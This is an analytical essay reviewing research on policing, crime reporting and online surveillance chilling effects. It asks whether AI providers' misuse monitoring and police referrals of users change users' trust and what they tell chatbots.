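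MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the trial in Scotland during the police's 2013 Christmas road safety campaign. They paired the country's 20 road policing units and randomly assigned one of each pair to the new approach. Officers had objected to a fixed script, so they received a list of key messages to work into each stop and a leaflet for the driver. The leaflet thanked drivers for their time, gave the reasons for the campaign and invited them to share their views.

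The new approach did not work. Ratings of officers' fairness and of satisfaction with the stop rose over the period in the comparison areas but not where officers used the messages. MacQueen and Bradford report these differences as significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than usual, and just 6.6 per cent of questionnaires came back. General trust in the police and their perceived legitimacy did not change significantly. Still, all seven measures worsened relative to the comparison areas, which one would not expect if the method worked reliably.

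Scottish officers already talked with drivers and tried to put them at ease, and at least 80 per cent of respondents answered positively on each question about the stop. The checklist may have made conversation stilted or lengthened the stops. *Where did it all go wrong?* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2016), a follow-up based on interviews and similar material, describes the trial as an "implementation failure – and more". In their slides, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford point to police culture and to how fairly officers felt their own organisation treated them. They conclude that it is hard to separate an intervention from the organisation that delivers it.

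Intensive training has done better than scripts. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, ran a randomised trial at crime hot spots, small areas with a lot of crime, in several American cities. Trained officers treated people more fairly and less disrespectfully, and they made fewer arrests. Residents had a better opinion of the police on harassment and violence, and crime fell. This is the best evidence that an authority can learn to behave more fairly and benefit from it. But the gains Weisburd and colleagues emphasise are in officers' conduct, residents' opinions and crime, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone became more willing to call the police.

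### The causal objection and Baltimore

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argue that nobody has shown that fair treatment causes compliance. One difficulty is that causation may run the other way. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, points out that people may see an officer's conduct as fair because they already accept the police's authority, and that people who break the law may come to think badly of the police. Either would produce the correlations in the surveys even if fair treatment had no effect.

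In his 2017 reply, Tyler largely agreed that there were too few experiments. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, answered that their main complaint was instead that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, and a polite traffic stop adds little to that. They also doubt that fairness does much to prevent robbery or assault, because nearly everyone accepts the laws against these crimes whatever they think of the police.

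Nagin and Telep think the police owe people fair treatment regardless of its effects, and they found some encouraging results on training, community policing and, less directly, body-worn cameras. Defenders of Tyler's model can also cite *Prying open the black box of causality*, which reanalyzed the Scottish data using causal mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. That analysis and a series of online experiments in Britain and the United States support the claim that an encounter affects legitimacy through how fair it seems. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the change lasts or that people act on it.

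Kuen's study in Baltimore is a better test of both. It used interviews from 2013–14, 2015 and 2017–18 with 617 residents, most of them from high-crime streets. Kuen took perceived procedural justice from the first round and legitimacy from the second. The outcome was whether residents said in the third round that they had called the police in the past year about a problem at home or in the neighbourhood. The analysis also controlled for whether they had called before, which should remove much of the difference between people who habitually call the police and people who never do.

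Each extra point on the four-point legitimacy scale went with 73 per cent higher odds of calling (an odds ratio of 1.73). Most residents gave similar answers, so a difference of one standard deviation is more typical than a whole point. It corresponds to a rise in the share who called from about 35 to about 40 in 100. Perceived procedural justice did not predict calling (an odds ratio of 0.95). It was also barely related to legitimacy two years later (a correlation of 0.11, against 0.41 in the pooled surveys), so it could have had little indirect effect on calling through legitimacy.

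There are reasons not to treat this result as a refutation. The estimate for procedural justice is imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The first-round questions covered respect and good motives but not voice or neutrality, which are the parts of fairness that an appeals procedure would mainly provide. Two of the three questions on legitimacy were about obeying the law in general, so the result may reflect how law-abiding people are more than how they view the police. Freddie Gray also died in April 2015, as the second round was starting, after an arrest that damaged the Baltimore police's reputation nationally. Kuen thinks his death is unlikely to have changed the results.

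Two other things strongly predicted calling the police. Residents who had called before the first interview had about three times the odds of calling again, and those who feared crime also had much higher odds of calling. People apparently call the police when they are used to doing so and want something done. Kuen therefore suggests that police ask residents for help more directly, and cites a project in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, where officers recruited influential residents at hot spots and reporting went up. Other evidence comes from studies of emergency calls, which count actual calls instead of asking people about them.

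### From the police to a private provider

The evidence for Tyler's model is therefore good on satisfaction, fair on attitudes to authority and limited on actual cooperation. All of it comes from encounters with the police, and AI providers differ from the police in ways that affect some steps of the model more than others.

The first step requires an encounter. A driver stopped by police hears the officer's tone and can ask questions, while a banned user typically gets a message and perhaps a form. The provider can still offer some voice through an appeal, and some neutrality by giving reasons that refer to a published rule, but respect and good motives are harder to convey in a standard text. The Scottish trial is discouraging because a checklist and a leaflet didn't help even when drivers were talking to a person. The closest tests of fairness in written messages involve social media users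 whose posts a platform has removed.

Referrals to the police complicate this further, because even a provider with a careful referral procedure can't control how the police and courts treat the user, which is the part the user will remember. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported dealt with deputies and later a court, and as far as is known she never spoke to anyone at Anthropic. If the deputies treated her badly, she might well have blamed the company that sent them.

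Most users will never be banned or reported, and will judge a provider by what they read about other people's cases. Nagin and Telep's argument about lifelong influences may apply less strongly here. ChatGPT has been available only since late 2022, so no one has a lifetime of experience with it, and few people have inherited a view of OpenAI from their families. These newer opinions may be easier to change, which could make fair treatment more effective for AI providers than for the police. It could also make one alarming news story count for more than a year of considerate notices.

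Whether fair treatment makes a provider seem legitimate depends on whether the user sees it as an authority. MacQueen and Bradford describe the theory as being about people who have power over us and represent groups we feel we belong to. The pooled surveys support the part about belonging, since people who identified with the police were considerably more likely to see them as legitimate (a correlation of about 0.55). Few subscribers probably identify with Anthropic in this way. They may accept that the company can set terms for its own product, as a gym can, without feeling any duty to obey terms they think are foolish.

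The effect could still transfer to AI providers, because researchers have found similar effects of fairness in workplaces, schools and families, not only in people's dealings with the state. But employees and pupils have a continuing relationship with someone in charge, which many chatbot users would say they lack. Much depends on why people value fairness. If they want a sign of their standing in a group, a software company has little to give them. The online experiments mentioned above pointed instead to people's sense of their own power. That explanation would apply better to AI providers, because a company that can read a user's messages and call the police is the stronger party, whether or not the user feels any loyalty to it.

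Legitimacy can produce compliance only while people remain under the authority's rules. Unlike a driver dealing with the police, a user who resents an AI provider can cancel and open an account elsewhere. Feelings of duty therefore probably matter less, and satisfaction more, than they do in policing. This helps providers, because the evidence from policing is strongest for the effect of fair treatment on satisfaction. A fair procedure may keep customers who would otherwise have left, but they may still not confide in the chatbot, since someone can be content with a service for writing emails and keep her worst thoughts to herself.

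Whether legitimacy leads to cooperation depends on what the provider hopes people will do. Baltimore residents were mostly asking for help with a problem, and the risk in calling fell largely on somebody else. The closest parallels among chatbot users are a sister who asks what to do about her brother's threats and a security researcher who reports a flaw. Disclosing one's own violent thoughts is much more like confessing, which the trials and surveys of policing did not measure. Fair treatment may be especially unlikely to make dangerous people cooperate. In *Normative, expressive, and personal factors associated with cooperation with police*, Nivette, Güçlü and colleagues (2024) followed people over time and found that those who had committed serious crimes were less likely to cooperate. They argue that people have to recognise a harm before they decide to do anything about it. If so, a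 man who sees nothing wrong in what he is planning would see no reason to report it.

Providers are better placed than the police to find out how much of the procedural justice model applies to their users. They could randomly vary the wording of ban notices and record what users do next, instead of relying on questionnaires that about nine in ten people ignore. Such tests would measure what makes people cooperate, but cooperating isn't always good for the person who does it. In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher argues that tactics for gaining compliance with the police need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. The same applies to tactics used by chatbot providers. If a warmer notice led someone like the Florida woman to write more freely, and the company kept the same rules for calling the police, her cooperation would make her more likely to be arrested.

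## What happens to crime reporting when trust in the police falls

Americans who distrust the police mostly say they would call them anyway. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) cites a survey in which 35 per cent of black respondents and 60 per cent of white respondents expected the police to take a burglary complaint seriously, yet 93 per cent and 90 per cent, respectively, said they would report the burglary. Either distrust reduces cooperation with the police very little, or people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Comparing records of emergency calls from before and after a police scandal can help to show which explanation is right.

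### Why call totals can mislead

The number of calls to 911, the American emergency number, depends on how much crime people encounter and how willing they are to report it. If a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and victims report half of them, the police get 500 calls. If a scandal cuts the reporting rate to 40 per cent and burglaries rise to 1,250, the police still get 500. Police crime statistics don't help much in separating the two changes, because the police learn about most burglaries from the same calls.

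Call totals can mislead when crime is also rising. A 2016 commentary from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, cites Chicago as a counterexample to the idea that scandals discourage reporting, because 911 calls there went up after the city released a video of an officer killing a teenager, Laquan McDonald. Calls about gunfire rose by 41 per cent, but homicides and shootings rose by nearly 50 per cent, so residents may have made slightly fewer calls per shooting than before.

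### The Milwaukee dispute

In October 2004, a group of mostly off-duty Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man they accused of stealing a badge. Most of the city first heard about it on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* ran a front-page story with a photograph of Jude's swollen face.

Desmond and colleagues used the city's 911 records to count weekly calls reporting crime in 596 neighbourhoods of about 1,000 people each, from March 2004 to December 2005. To estimate how many calls the city would have received without the story, they extended the earlier trend into the months after it and adjusted for season, recorded crime and the make-up of each neighbourhood. In the year after the story, the city received about 110,000 calls, which was about 22,200, or roughly one in six, fewer than estimated. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56 per cent of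 the shortfall. In white neighbourhoods, calls fell only slightly and rose above the expected level within a year.

Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, did not fall. Crime calls from black neighbourhoods also had not changed in the weeks right after the beating, when few people knew of it. Both facts fit the explanation that the news story discouraged people from calling. But the estimated loss built up gradually, with no sudden drop in calls when the story came out, so its size depended on the curve that the researchers fitted to the later weeks.

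That curve depended heavily on one week of data. *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) found that the last week, 47 weeks after the story, was a large outlier. A point at the end of a fitted curve affects its shape more than one in the middle. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant effect on crime calls overall or on calls about violence. Methods that relied less on the later weeks found no decline in black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the whole city, and the raw counts were stable around the date of the story.

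In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) dropped the outlier and argued that the stable call counts were themselves a sign of lower reporting. Crime in Milwaukee is lowest in February, and as the weather warmed, recorded crime rose but calls stayed fairly flat, which suggests that people made fewer calls per crime. After also adjusting for weekly temperature, they again found that calls fell below the expected level, though calls recovered within a few months.

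After this exchange, the figure of 22,200 is no longer supported, because it came from the model with the outlier. The original claim that the effect lasted for over a year is also unsupported, because the data stopped 47 weeks after the story and anything longer came from extending the curve. The evidence may still support a dip of a few months. However, that result depends on a temperature adjustment which is reasonable in itself, but which the researchers added only after their first result had failed.

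Desmond and colleagues also looked at three other cases. Crime calls in Milwaukee fell after the local press reported another police beating, of Danyall Simpson, and after New York police killed Sean Bell. They rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland. The Simpson and Bell stories broke twelve weeks apart, and the researchers compared the year before each story with the year after, so the two comparisons used largely the same calls.

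### Calls per gunshot after George Floyd's murder

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, used a measure of crime that doesn't depend on people's willingness to call the police. In many American cities, microphones on buildings detect and locate gunfire. The call-to-shot ratio is the number of 911 calls in an area divided by the number of detected shots. If gunfire increases and people are as willing to report it as before, calls should increase too, leaving the ratio about the same. The ratio should fall if people become less willing to report gunfire.

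The researchers applied the measure to thirteen cities, including Minneapolis, where a police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Their data for that year cover 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots, all from neighbourhoods with microphones, which tend to be poorer and less white than the rest of their cities. The ratio of calls to shots fell by more than half after the murder and stayed low until the end of the year. The size of the change varied considerably depending on the measure used.

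| Measure used by Ang and colleagues | Change after the murder |
|---|---|
| All police-related 911 calls per detected shot | Down by more than 50% |
| The same, without traffic stops and other police-initiated entries | Down by more than 50% |
| All police-related 911 calls per person killed or injured by gunfire | Down by about 75% |
| Calls about shots fired per detected shot | Down by 22% |
| Crimes that victims did not report mainly because they distrusted the police | Up by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of about 13% |

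The fall of more than 50 per cent in 911 calls per detected shot probably overstates how much people's willingness to call changed. Calls fell by nearly a quarter, but detected shots more than doubled, which alone would have more than halved the ratio. Most 911 calls are about things like burglaries and noisy neighbours, which don't double because gunfire does. Counting only calls about gunfire is fairer, though cities label such calls inconsistently. On that measure the fall was 22 per cent, and calls about gunfire rose for about four weeks, during the protests, before they dropped.

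City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, raised a different objection in a 2021 critique of an early draft. Many cities' call records include entries that officers make themselves, so the ratio can fall because officers are doing less. In five cities whose records separate the two, calls from civilians showed no meaningful decline. Ang and colleagues later excluded traffic and pedestrian stops and got much the same result, but this left in other officer entries, including offences that a resident might have reported. The five-city check, however, didn't compare calls with crime. If gunfire rose in those cities as it did elsewhere, a steady number of calls could mean that residents were reporting a smaller share of crime.

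The last row of the table comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which records whether people have been victims of crime, whether they told the police and, if not, why. It is the most direct evidence that distrust kept people from calling, but it suggests a much smaller effect, between one and two extra unreported crimes per hundred. "Distrust" here includes the belief that the police would be too slow or wouldn't care, which in the summer of 2020 may sometimes have been a reasonable guess based on how busy they were.

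A case probably has to be very widely known to have any effect beyond its own neighbourhood. In a 2023 draft, Ang and colleagues found a similar drop in two cities after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. They found none after the five police killings that Americans searched for most in the year before Floyd's death. At its peak, each of those five drew less than 4 per cent as many searches as Brown's. Less well-known cases may still have local effects. According to Ang and colleagues, Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) found that after police shootings in Minneapolis, gunfire rose by 3 to 6 per cent on the affected blocks while calls did not change.

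The 2023 draft also tracked the ratio until just after April 2021, when a jury convicted Floyd's murderer, and found little sign of recovery. But gunfire stayed high through the end of 2020, so the low ratio is weak evidence that distrust lasted as long.

### Muslim Americans and counterterrorism policing

Counterterrorism policing after the September 2001 attacks resembles misuse monitoring more closely than police violence does. The authorities secretly watched a large group to find a few dangerous people, while also wanting its members to report what they knew. *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq, 2010) tested whether the process-based model held under these conditions. It used a telephone survey of 300 Muslims in New York City, conducted between March and June 2009 with a response rate of 47 per cent.

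Respondents' willingness to report depended heavily on the scenario. Ninety-six per cent said they would probably go to the police if they overheard someone discussing a decision to help plant explosives. The share was 75 per cent for someone who talked about going abroad to fight for Muslims, 68 per cent for someone who read extremist religious literature, and 48 per cent for someone who left a mosque without explanation. People seem most willing to report when the danger is obvious, and those are the cases where a provider's reviewers least need help.

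About half the respondents (51 per cent) thought the police at least sometimes listened to the phone calls or read the emails of people in their community. Those who thought the police used such covert methods more often were no less willing to report a threat, after Tyler and colleagues controlled for other attitudes. Respondents were more willing to report if they thought the government had considered their community's views when making counterterrorism policies. How fairly the police carried out those policies did not significantly predict willingness to report a threat, although it did predict willingness to help the police in general. If the same holds for AI providers, consulting users about the rules for referrals may increase reporting more than applying those rules politely.

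The effect of being consulted was small, however. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that belief were, on average, 0.19 standard deviations more willing to report. Feeling American was a stronger predictor (0.28), but an AI provider has no obvious equivalent. Among people who doubted that terrorism was a serious risk, those who saw more police intrusion regarded the police as less legitimate and were less cooperative, but there was no significant link among people who took the risk seriously.

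All of this evidence concerns what people said they would do. Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure actual cooperation, but cite earlier research in which intentions predicted behaviour. However, their respondents had an unusual reason to sound cooperative, because a stranger had telephoned to ask whether they would report supporters of al-Qaeda, and about half of them thought the police might be listening to calls in their community. Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer (2011), in *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing*, also surveyed 300 Muslims in London by telephone.

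Evidence of actual reports is scarcer. According to the ISPU, a research organisation that studies American Muslims, Muslim communities turned in the suspect in more than 40 per cent of the terrorism cases brought against American Muslims since September 2001. So people still came forward under heavy surveillance. But the figure leaves out anyone who went unreported, so it can't show whether more people would have come forward under lighter surveillance.

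In the New York survey, however, 20 per cent of respondents had changed how often they attended group prayers at a mosque, either somewhat or a great deal, because of concerns about law enforcement, and 22 per cent had changed how they dressed in public. Questions about reporting would not have revealed this harm. People can remain willing to report a bomb plot while becoming more guarded in their own lawful behaviour. If chatbot users react the same way, a provider might receive as many reports about other people as before but learn less about the users themselves.

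### Immigration enforcement and Latino victims

Research on immigration enforcement comes closer to showing what people do when they fear where their information will go. Local jails had always sent the fingerprints of people they booked to the FBI. In 2008 the US government began Secure Communities, which also sent the fingerprints automatically to the Department of Homeland Security to check whether it could deport the person. The programme applied to people under arrest, not to victims or witnesses, but many Latinos came to see any contact with the police as a risk. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) cites a 2012 survey in which 44 per cent of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police if they were victims of a crime, because they feared questions about their own immigration status or that of people they knew. The share was 70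 per cent among unauthorised immigrants and 28 per cent among Latinos born in the United States.

Gonçalves and colleagues used the same victimisation survey as Ang and colleagues to find out whether people acted on this fear. The survey counts crimes whether or not the victim told the police, so researchers can distinguish a fall in reporting from a fall in crime. The government had introduced the programme county by county, for largely technical reasons, so they could compare counties that had joined with counties that had not yet joined. Before the programme, Hispanic victims reported 33 per cent of crimes. Afterwards the rate fell by 9 percentage points, or more than a quarter. Reporting by non-Hispanic victims did not change.

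Crime against Hispanic people rose by 16 per cent, probably because offenders had less reason to fear that their victims would call the police. The number of crimes reported to the police stayed about the same, as in the burglary example above, which is why earlier researchers who relied on police statistics found no effect. A 2026 version of *Community Engagement and Public Safety* estimates that a 10 per cent fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9 per cent. The 2024 version put the increase at about 5 per cent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

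These are people's own accounts of whether they called the police, and some may misremember or prefer not to say. But they concern crimes that had already happened, so they are much better evidence than a prediction. This study also provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect among the studies, because it compares counties.

Reporting can recover when the authorities narrow their enforcement. The federal government later limited its immigration enforcement priorities to immigrants who threatened public safety, and Hispanic residents of Dallas then reported more crimes. *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting* (Jácome, 2022) explains that unauthorised immigrants who had committed no crime now had less to fear from calling the police, while those convicted of serious crimes were as likely as before to face detention. An AI provider could try something similar by limiting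 referrals to a few serious dangers and announcing the limit, although users would have to hear about it and believe it.

### What this suggests for AI providers

A publicised case of perceived unfairness can reduce reporting, but the evidence points to a moderate effect in most places. After Floyd's murder, which almost everyone in the country had heard of, calls about gunfire fell by perhaps a fifth relative to the amount of gunfire. Reporting may also have fallen for a few months after the story about Jude, but this is disputed. The arrest of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported was far less shocking than either case, and most referrals never make the news. One such story would probably have little effect on how chatbot users in general behave, and any effect would probably fade.

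A standing policy that makes people fear for themselves or their families seems to do more lasting damage. Secure Communities made Hispanic victims less likely to report crimes, including many who were not themselves at risk of deportation, and had no measurable effect on reporting by other people. The comparable chatbot users are those who could imagine a referral happening to them or a relative, such as a man with violent thoughts he doesn't intend to act on, or a woman whose brother has been making threats. A survey of all subscribers could easily miss a large change among these users, because most people use chatbots for work or homework and have nothing like this to disclose.

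Desmond and colleagues suggest that Milwaukee residents went back to calling 911 because they had few alternatives when they saw or suffered a crime. Chatbot users do have alternatives, so they may never return to a provider they have stopped trusting.

Providers will also find such a loss hard to detect. If flags for violence fall after a widely reported arrest, there may be fewer dangerous users, or the same users may be choosing their words more carefully. Providers have no equivalent of rooftop gunshot sensors to help them distinguish between these explanations. The closest substitute is probably an independent, anonymous survey like the one that revealed the effect of Secure Communities. It would ask people whether they had faced a dangerous situation and whether they had told a chatbot about it.

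## Does being watched change what people tell a chatbot?

Misuse monitoring makes a user hold something back only if she knows about it, thinks the provider is likely to notice what she writes, fears what would happen next, and has something to withhold. Suppose a man keeps imagining hurting his brother-in-law but has no intention of doing it. He will write as freely as he would without monitoring if he has never heard that providers check conversations, assumes nobody could pick out his chat among millions, or thinks the worst that can happen is a list of helplines. Someone who knows the provider's policy and dreads the police, but uses the chatbot only for recipes, has nothing to withhold.

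What people tell a chatbot depends on what they believe about monitoring, and they may be wrong. Someone who thinks a remark about suicide will bring the police may keep quiet, although OpenAI's policy is to refer only cases of harm to others. After OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quoted an AI developer who thought it reasonable to suspect ChatGPT of passing "interesting" content to the US government. A user who believes this will be more guarded than OpenAI's stated policy warrants. But OpenAI had put the announcement in the middle of a long blog post about mental health, so many users probably never saw it.

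Because all four conditions must hold, an effect can be serious for a few people but hard to detect across all users. Suppose that half of users know about the monitoring, half of those think detection is likely, half of those fear the consequence, and one user in twenty has something to withhold. If these factors are independent, about 6 users in 1,000 will hold back, which is one in eight of those with something to withhold.

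### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden revelations

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes lawful behaviour online dates from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, had leaked. The documents showed that the US government was collecting phone records and data from internet companies. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 87 per cent of American adults had heard something about the government's monitoring, and 43 per cent had heard a lot.

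The legal scholar Jon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He started from a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Between January 2012 and August 2014 these articles had about 81 million views. Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the revelations than before, but readership might have been falling anyway. Penney therefore fitted an equation that separates a sudden change from a trend:

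views in a month = β₀ + β₁ × month number + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the revelations + error

"After" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the trend before the revelations. β₂ measures the jump or drop at the time of the revelations, and β₃ measures any change in the trend afterwards.

The first estimate was an immediate drop in views of more than 30 per cent. A surge in views of the article on Hamas during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014 distorted that figure. When Penney left that article out, the drop was just under 25 per cent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

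| Articles in Penney's analysis | Immediate drop | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and similar, without outliers | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | No |

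English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views at the same time, which leaves about 10 percentage points of the drop in views of the terrorism articles unexplained. Some of that may be seasonal, because many schools and universities break up around June and the equation has no term for the time of year. If students make up an unusually large share of the people who read about terrorism, the summer holidays would reduce views of those articles more than views of the rest.

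Penney's comparison with articles about domestic security should help with this problem, but the result depends on the model. In one version, the terrorism articles lost 26 per cent of their views and the domestic security articles lost 19 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. In another, which allows for the fact that neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, the losses were 25 and 7 per cent, which looks like a chilling effect. Penney also fitted a separate model to each group, which doesn't test whether the groups differ.

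The sensitivity ratings give only weak support to the idea that fear kept readers away. Penney had 415 internet users rate how likely they would be to avoid the topics under government monitoring, and their answers averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is below the midpoint. The 30 most sensitive articles also lost hardly more readers than the full set, although one would expect fear to cause a larger loss there.

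The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the Wikipedia community's newspaper, adds that Penney's data covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. This weakens the claim of a lasting decline, especially since Penney compared the desktop data with sitewide figures that covered all devices. But the shift to phones is a poor explanation for a drop within a single month, because people don't all change devices at once.

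Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already used the revelations to study Google searches. They tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries and had independent raters judge how sensitive each term was. In the United States, searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 5 per cent. Tucker reported in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) that people outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms. This result may be more relevant to chatbots, since far more people have embarrassing problems than dangerous ones.

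*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, called the claim in news reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" but accepted that there had been a small, definite change. Penney points out that the Google data ended in December 2013, that there was no true control group, and that people may have run the same searches on another search engine. Similarly, a user who leaves one chatbot provider may confide just as much elsewhere.

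It is also uncertain how long such effects last. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, found an immediate change in behaviour that "faded quickly". Penney also cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing publicity online did little to make people conform. Participants chose whether to accept the risk, so those who took it may have been people who would have conformed anyway.

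This evidence suggests that one of the most widely reported surveillance scandals in history reduced lawful reading and searching on sensitive topics by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, for an unknown time. Monitoring could have a larger or smaller effect on what people confide to a chatbot. Chatbot users are usually logged in and write about themselves in their own words, so they have more to fear than someone who opens an encyclopedia article. But they also get replies that fit their situation, so they lose more by staying silent.

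### What people say they would do

People predict much larger effects in surveys. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) reports a March 2014 survey that asked 1,212 American internet users about hypothetical situations. Sixty-two per cent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. Even more said they would be more careful. On this point, Penney also asked about monitoring by an internet company.

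| Situation in Penney's survey | More careful about what they say online | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a legal notice about one's own online activity | 81% | 59% |
| Government monitoring | 78% | 78% |
| Seeing a friend's post about receiving a legal notice | 76% | 77% |
| Monitoring by an internet company | 61% | 65% |

Penney suggests that company monitoring had less effect because people expect companies to protect only their own narrow interests, such as profit. That expectation is wrong for a company that may call the police. An AI provider probably falls between the company and the government in the table, and closer to the government for users who have heard about police referrals.

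The result for the friend's notice suggests that people can become more careful because of what happens to someone else. News of the Florida arrest could affect chatbot users in the same way, although a stranger's case is easier to dismiss than a friend's because users can tell themselves they would never threaten a sheriff's office.

These figures almost certainly overstate how much people would change their behavior. Like the surveys about calling the police, this one recorded only intentions, and it described the monitoring to people who might never have noticed it themselves. The Google data give another reason for caution, although they measured something different. Actual searches for risky terms fell by about 5%, while well over half of the survey's respondents expected to write less about some topics.

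The survey does draw attention to a kind of chilling effect that does not show up in counts of views and searches. A careful user may still open a conversation, but write "I've been angry lately" instead of describing what he imagines doing. The chatbot then responds to ordinary anger, the provider's software flags nothing, and he appears in the provider's statistics as a satisfied customer with a minor problem.

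### How chatbot users think about privacy

Recent research suggests that chatbot users often give little thought to the company behind the chatbot when they write. This is less true of people who use AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of services such as Replika and Character.AI in February and March 2025, and distinguished between privacy towards the companion and privacy towards the company. Participants were very open with the companion because it was always available and did not judge them. They were warier of the company and took steps to keep personal information from it, but many felt powerless over what it did with their data.

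One participant told the companion about relationships and sex, and shared secrets in the "medium range" but not the deepest ones. A chilling effect would produce this kind of partial withholding, but misuse monitoring may not be the cause, since people also keep their deepest secrets from friends.

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users between June and August 2025 for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma. Almost all still regarded its empathy as a simulation, and one found it easier to be open because a computer program could not make them feel embarrassed.

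Most of the 21 chatbot users Cao and colleagues interviewed took no steps to protect their privacy. One worried about who might see or analyse what users typed, and contrasted chatbots with health professionals, who have a legal duty of confidentiality. A few others assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their information. If many users assume this, a warm tone makes them less afraid of consequences even though the rules for referral stay the same. But the study selected people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, and all of them had used one for therapy or companionship, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is.

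Users may also know about a risk but not think of it while typing. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study in which ten computer science students used a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails. At first they focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In a later session, an on-screen panel flagged names, addresses and similar details before each message was sent, and the students did more to protect them. These details came from the researchers' materials, not the students' own lives. The session with the panel also always came second, so practice may explain part of the change.

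*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested a similar idea on 188 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a mildly sensitive topic. One group's answers went to the researchers unchanged, another group could edit the transcript freely, and a third could edit it with suggestions from an AI model that highlighted identifying details. In the opening questions about personal background, the group with AI suggestions edited 48 per cent of their messages, compared with 2 per cent in the free-editing group. The final transcripts of the group with AI suggestions contained far fewer identifying details, but all three groups reported similar comfort with what they had disclosed. People who edited freely sometimes added personal information instead of removing it.

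When people decide what to tell a chatbot about their health, the expected benefit of an answer seems to matter more than the risk. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults in September 2025 to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and using a chatbot for it. Their willingness to share personal information averaged 2.6 out of 5. Each standard deviation increase in perceived benefits was associated with a 0.46 standard deviation increase in willingness, and each standard deviation increase in perceived risks with a 0.18 standard deviation decrease.

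Beets and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to disclose between more and less sensitive conditions. This is weak evidence that shame doesn't deter people from telling a chatbot things, because participants only imagined having the condition. The study also didn't test the effect of legal risk, since nobody has reason to fear the police over anaemia or an eating disorder. Its measure of risk averaged ten separate worries, including leaks of private information, so it could hide a strong fear of one particular consequence.

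### Why people who value privacy go on disclosing

People often say they care about privacy and then give personal information away. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and it is a serious reason to doubt that monitoring silences many users. The participants in Cao and colleagues' interviews fit this pattern. Some raised privacy concerns before the interviewers mentioned privacy, yet most did nothing about them. If worry rarely changes what people do, surveys in which people predict their own caution are poor evidence of harm.

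How far the paradox reassures providers depends on its cause. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to defaults and effort, saying that people left their transcripts alone because that was easiest and protected themselves once it took a single click. If so, users disclose because they aren't paying attention to the risk, and an alarming news story might change that. If they have instead weighed the risk and decided the answer is worth it, one more story should make little difference. Each explanation is probably true of some people.

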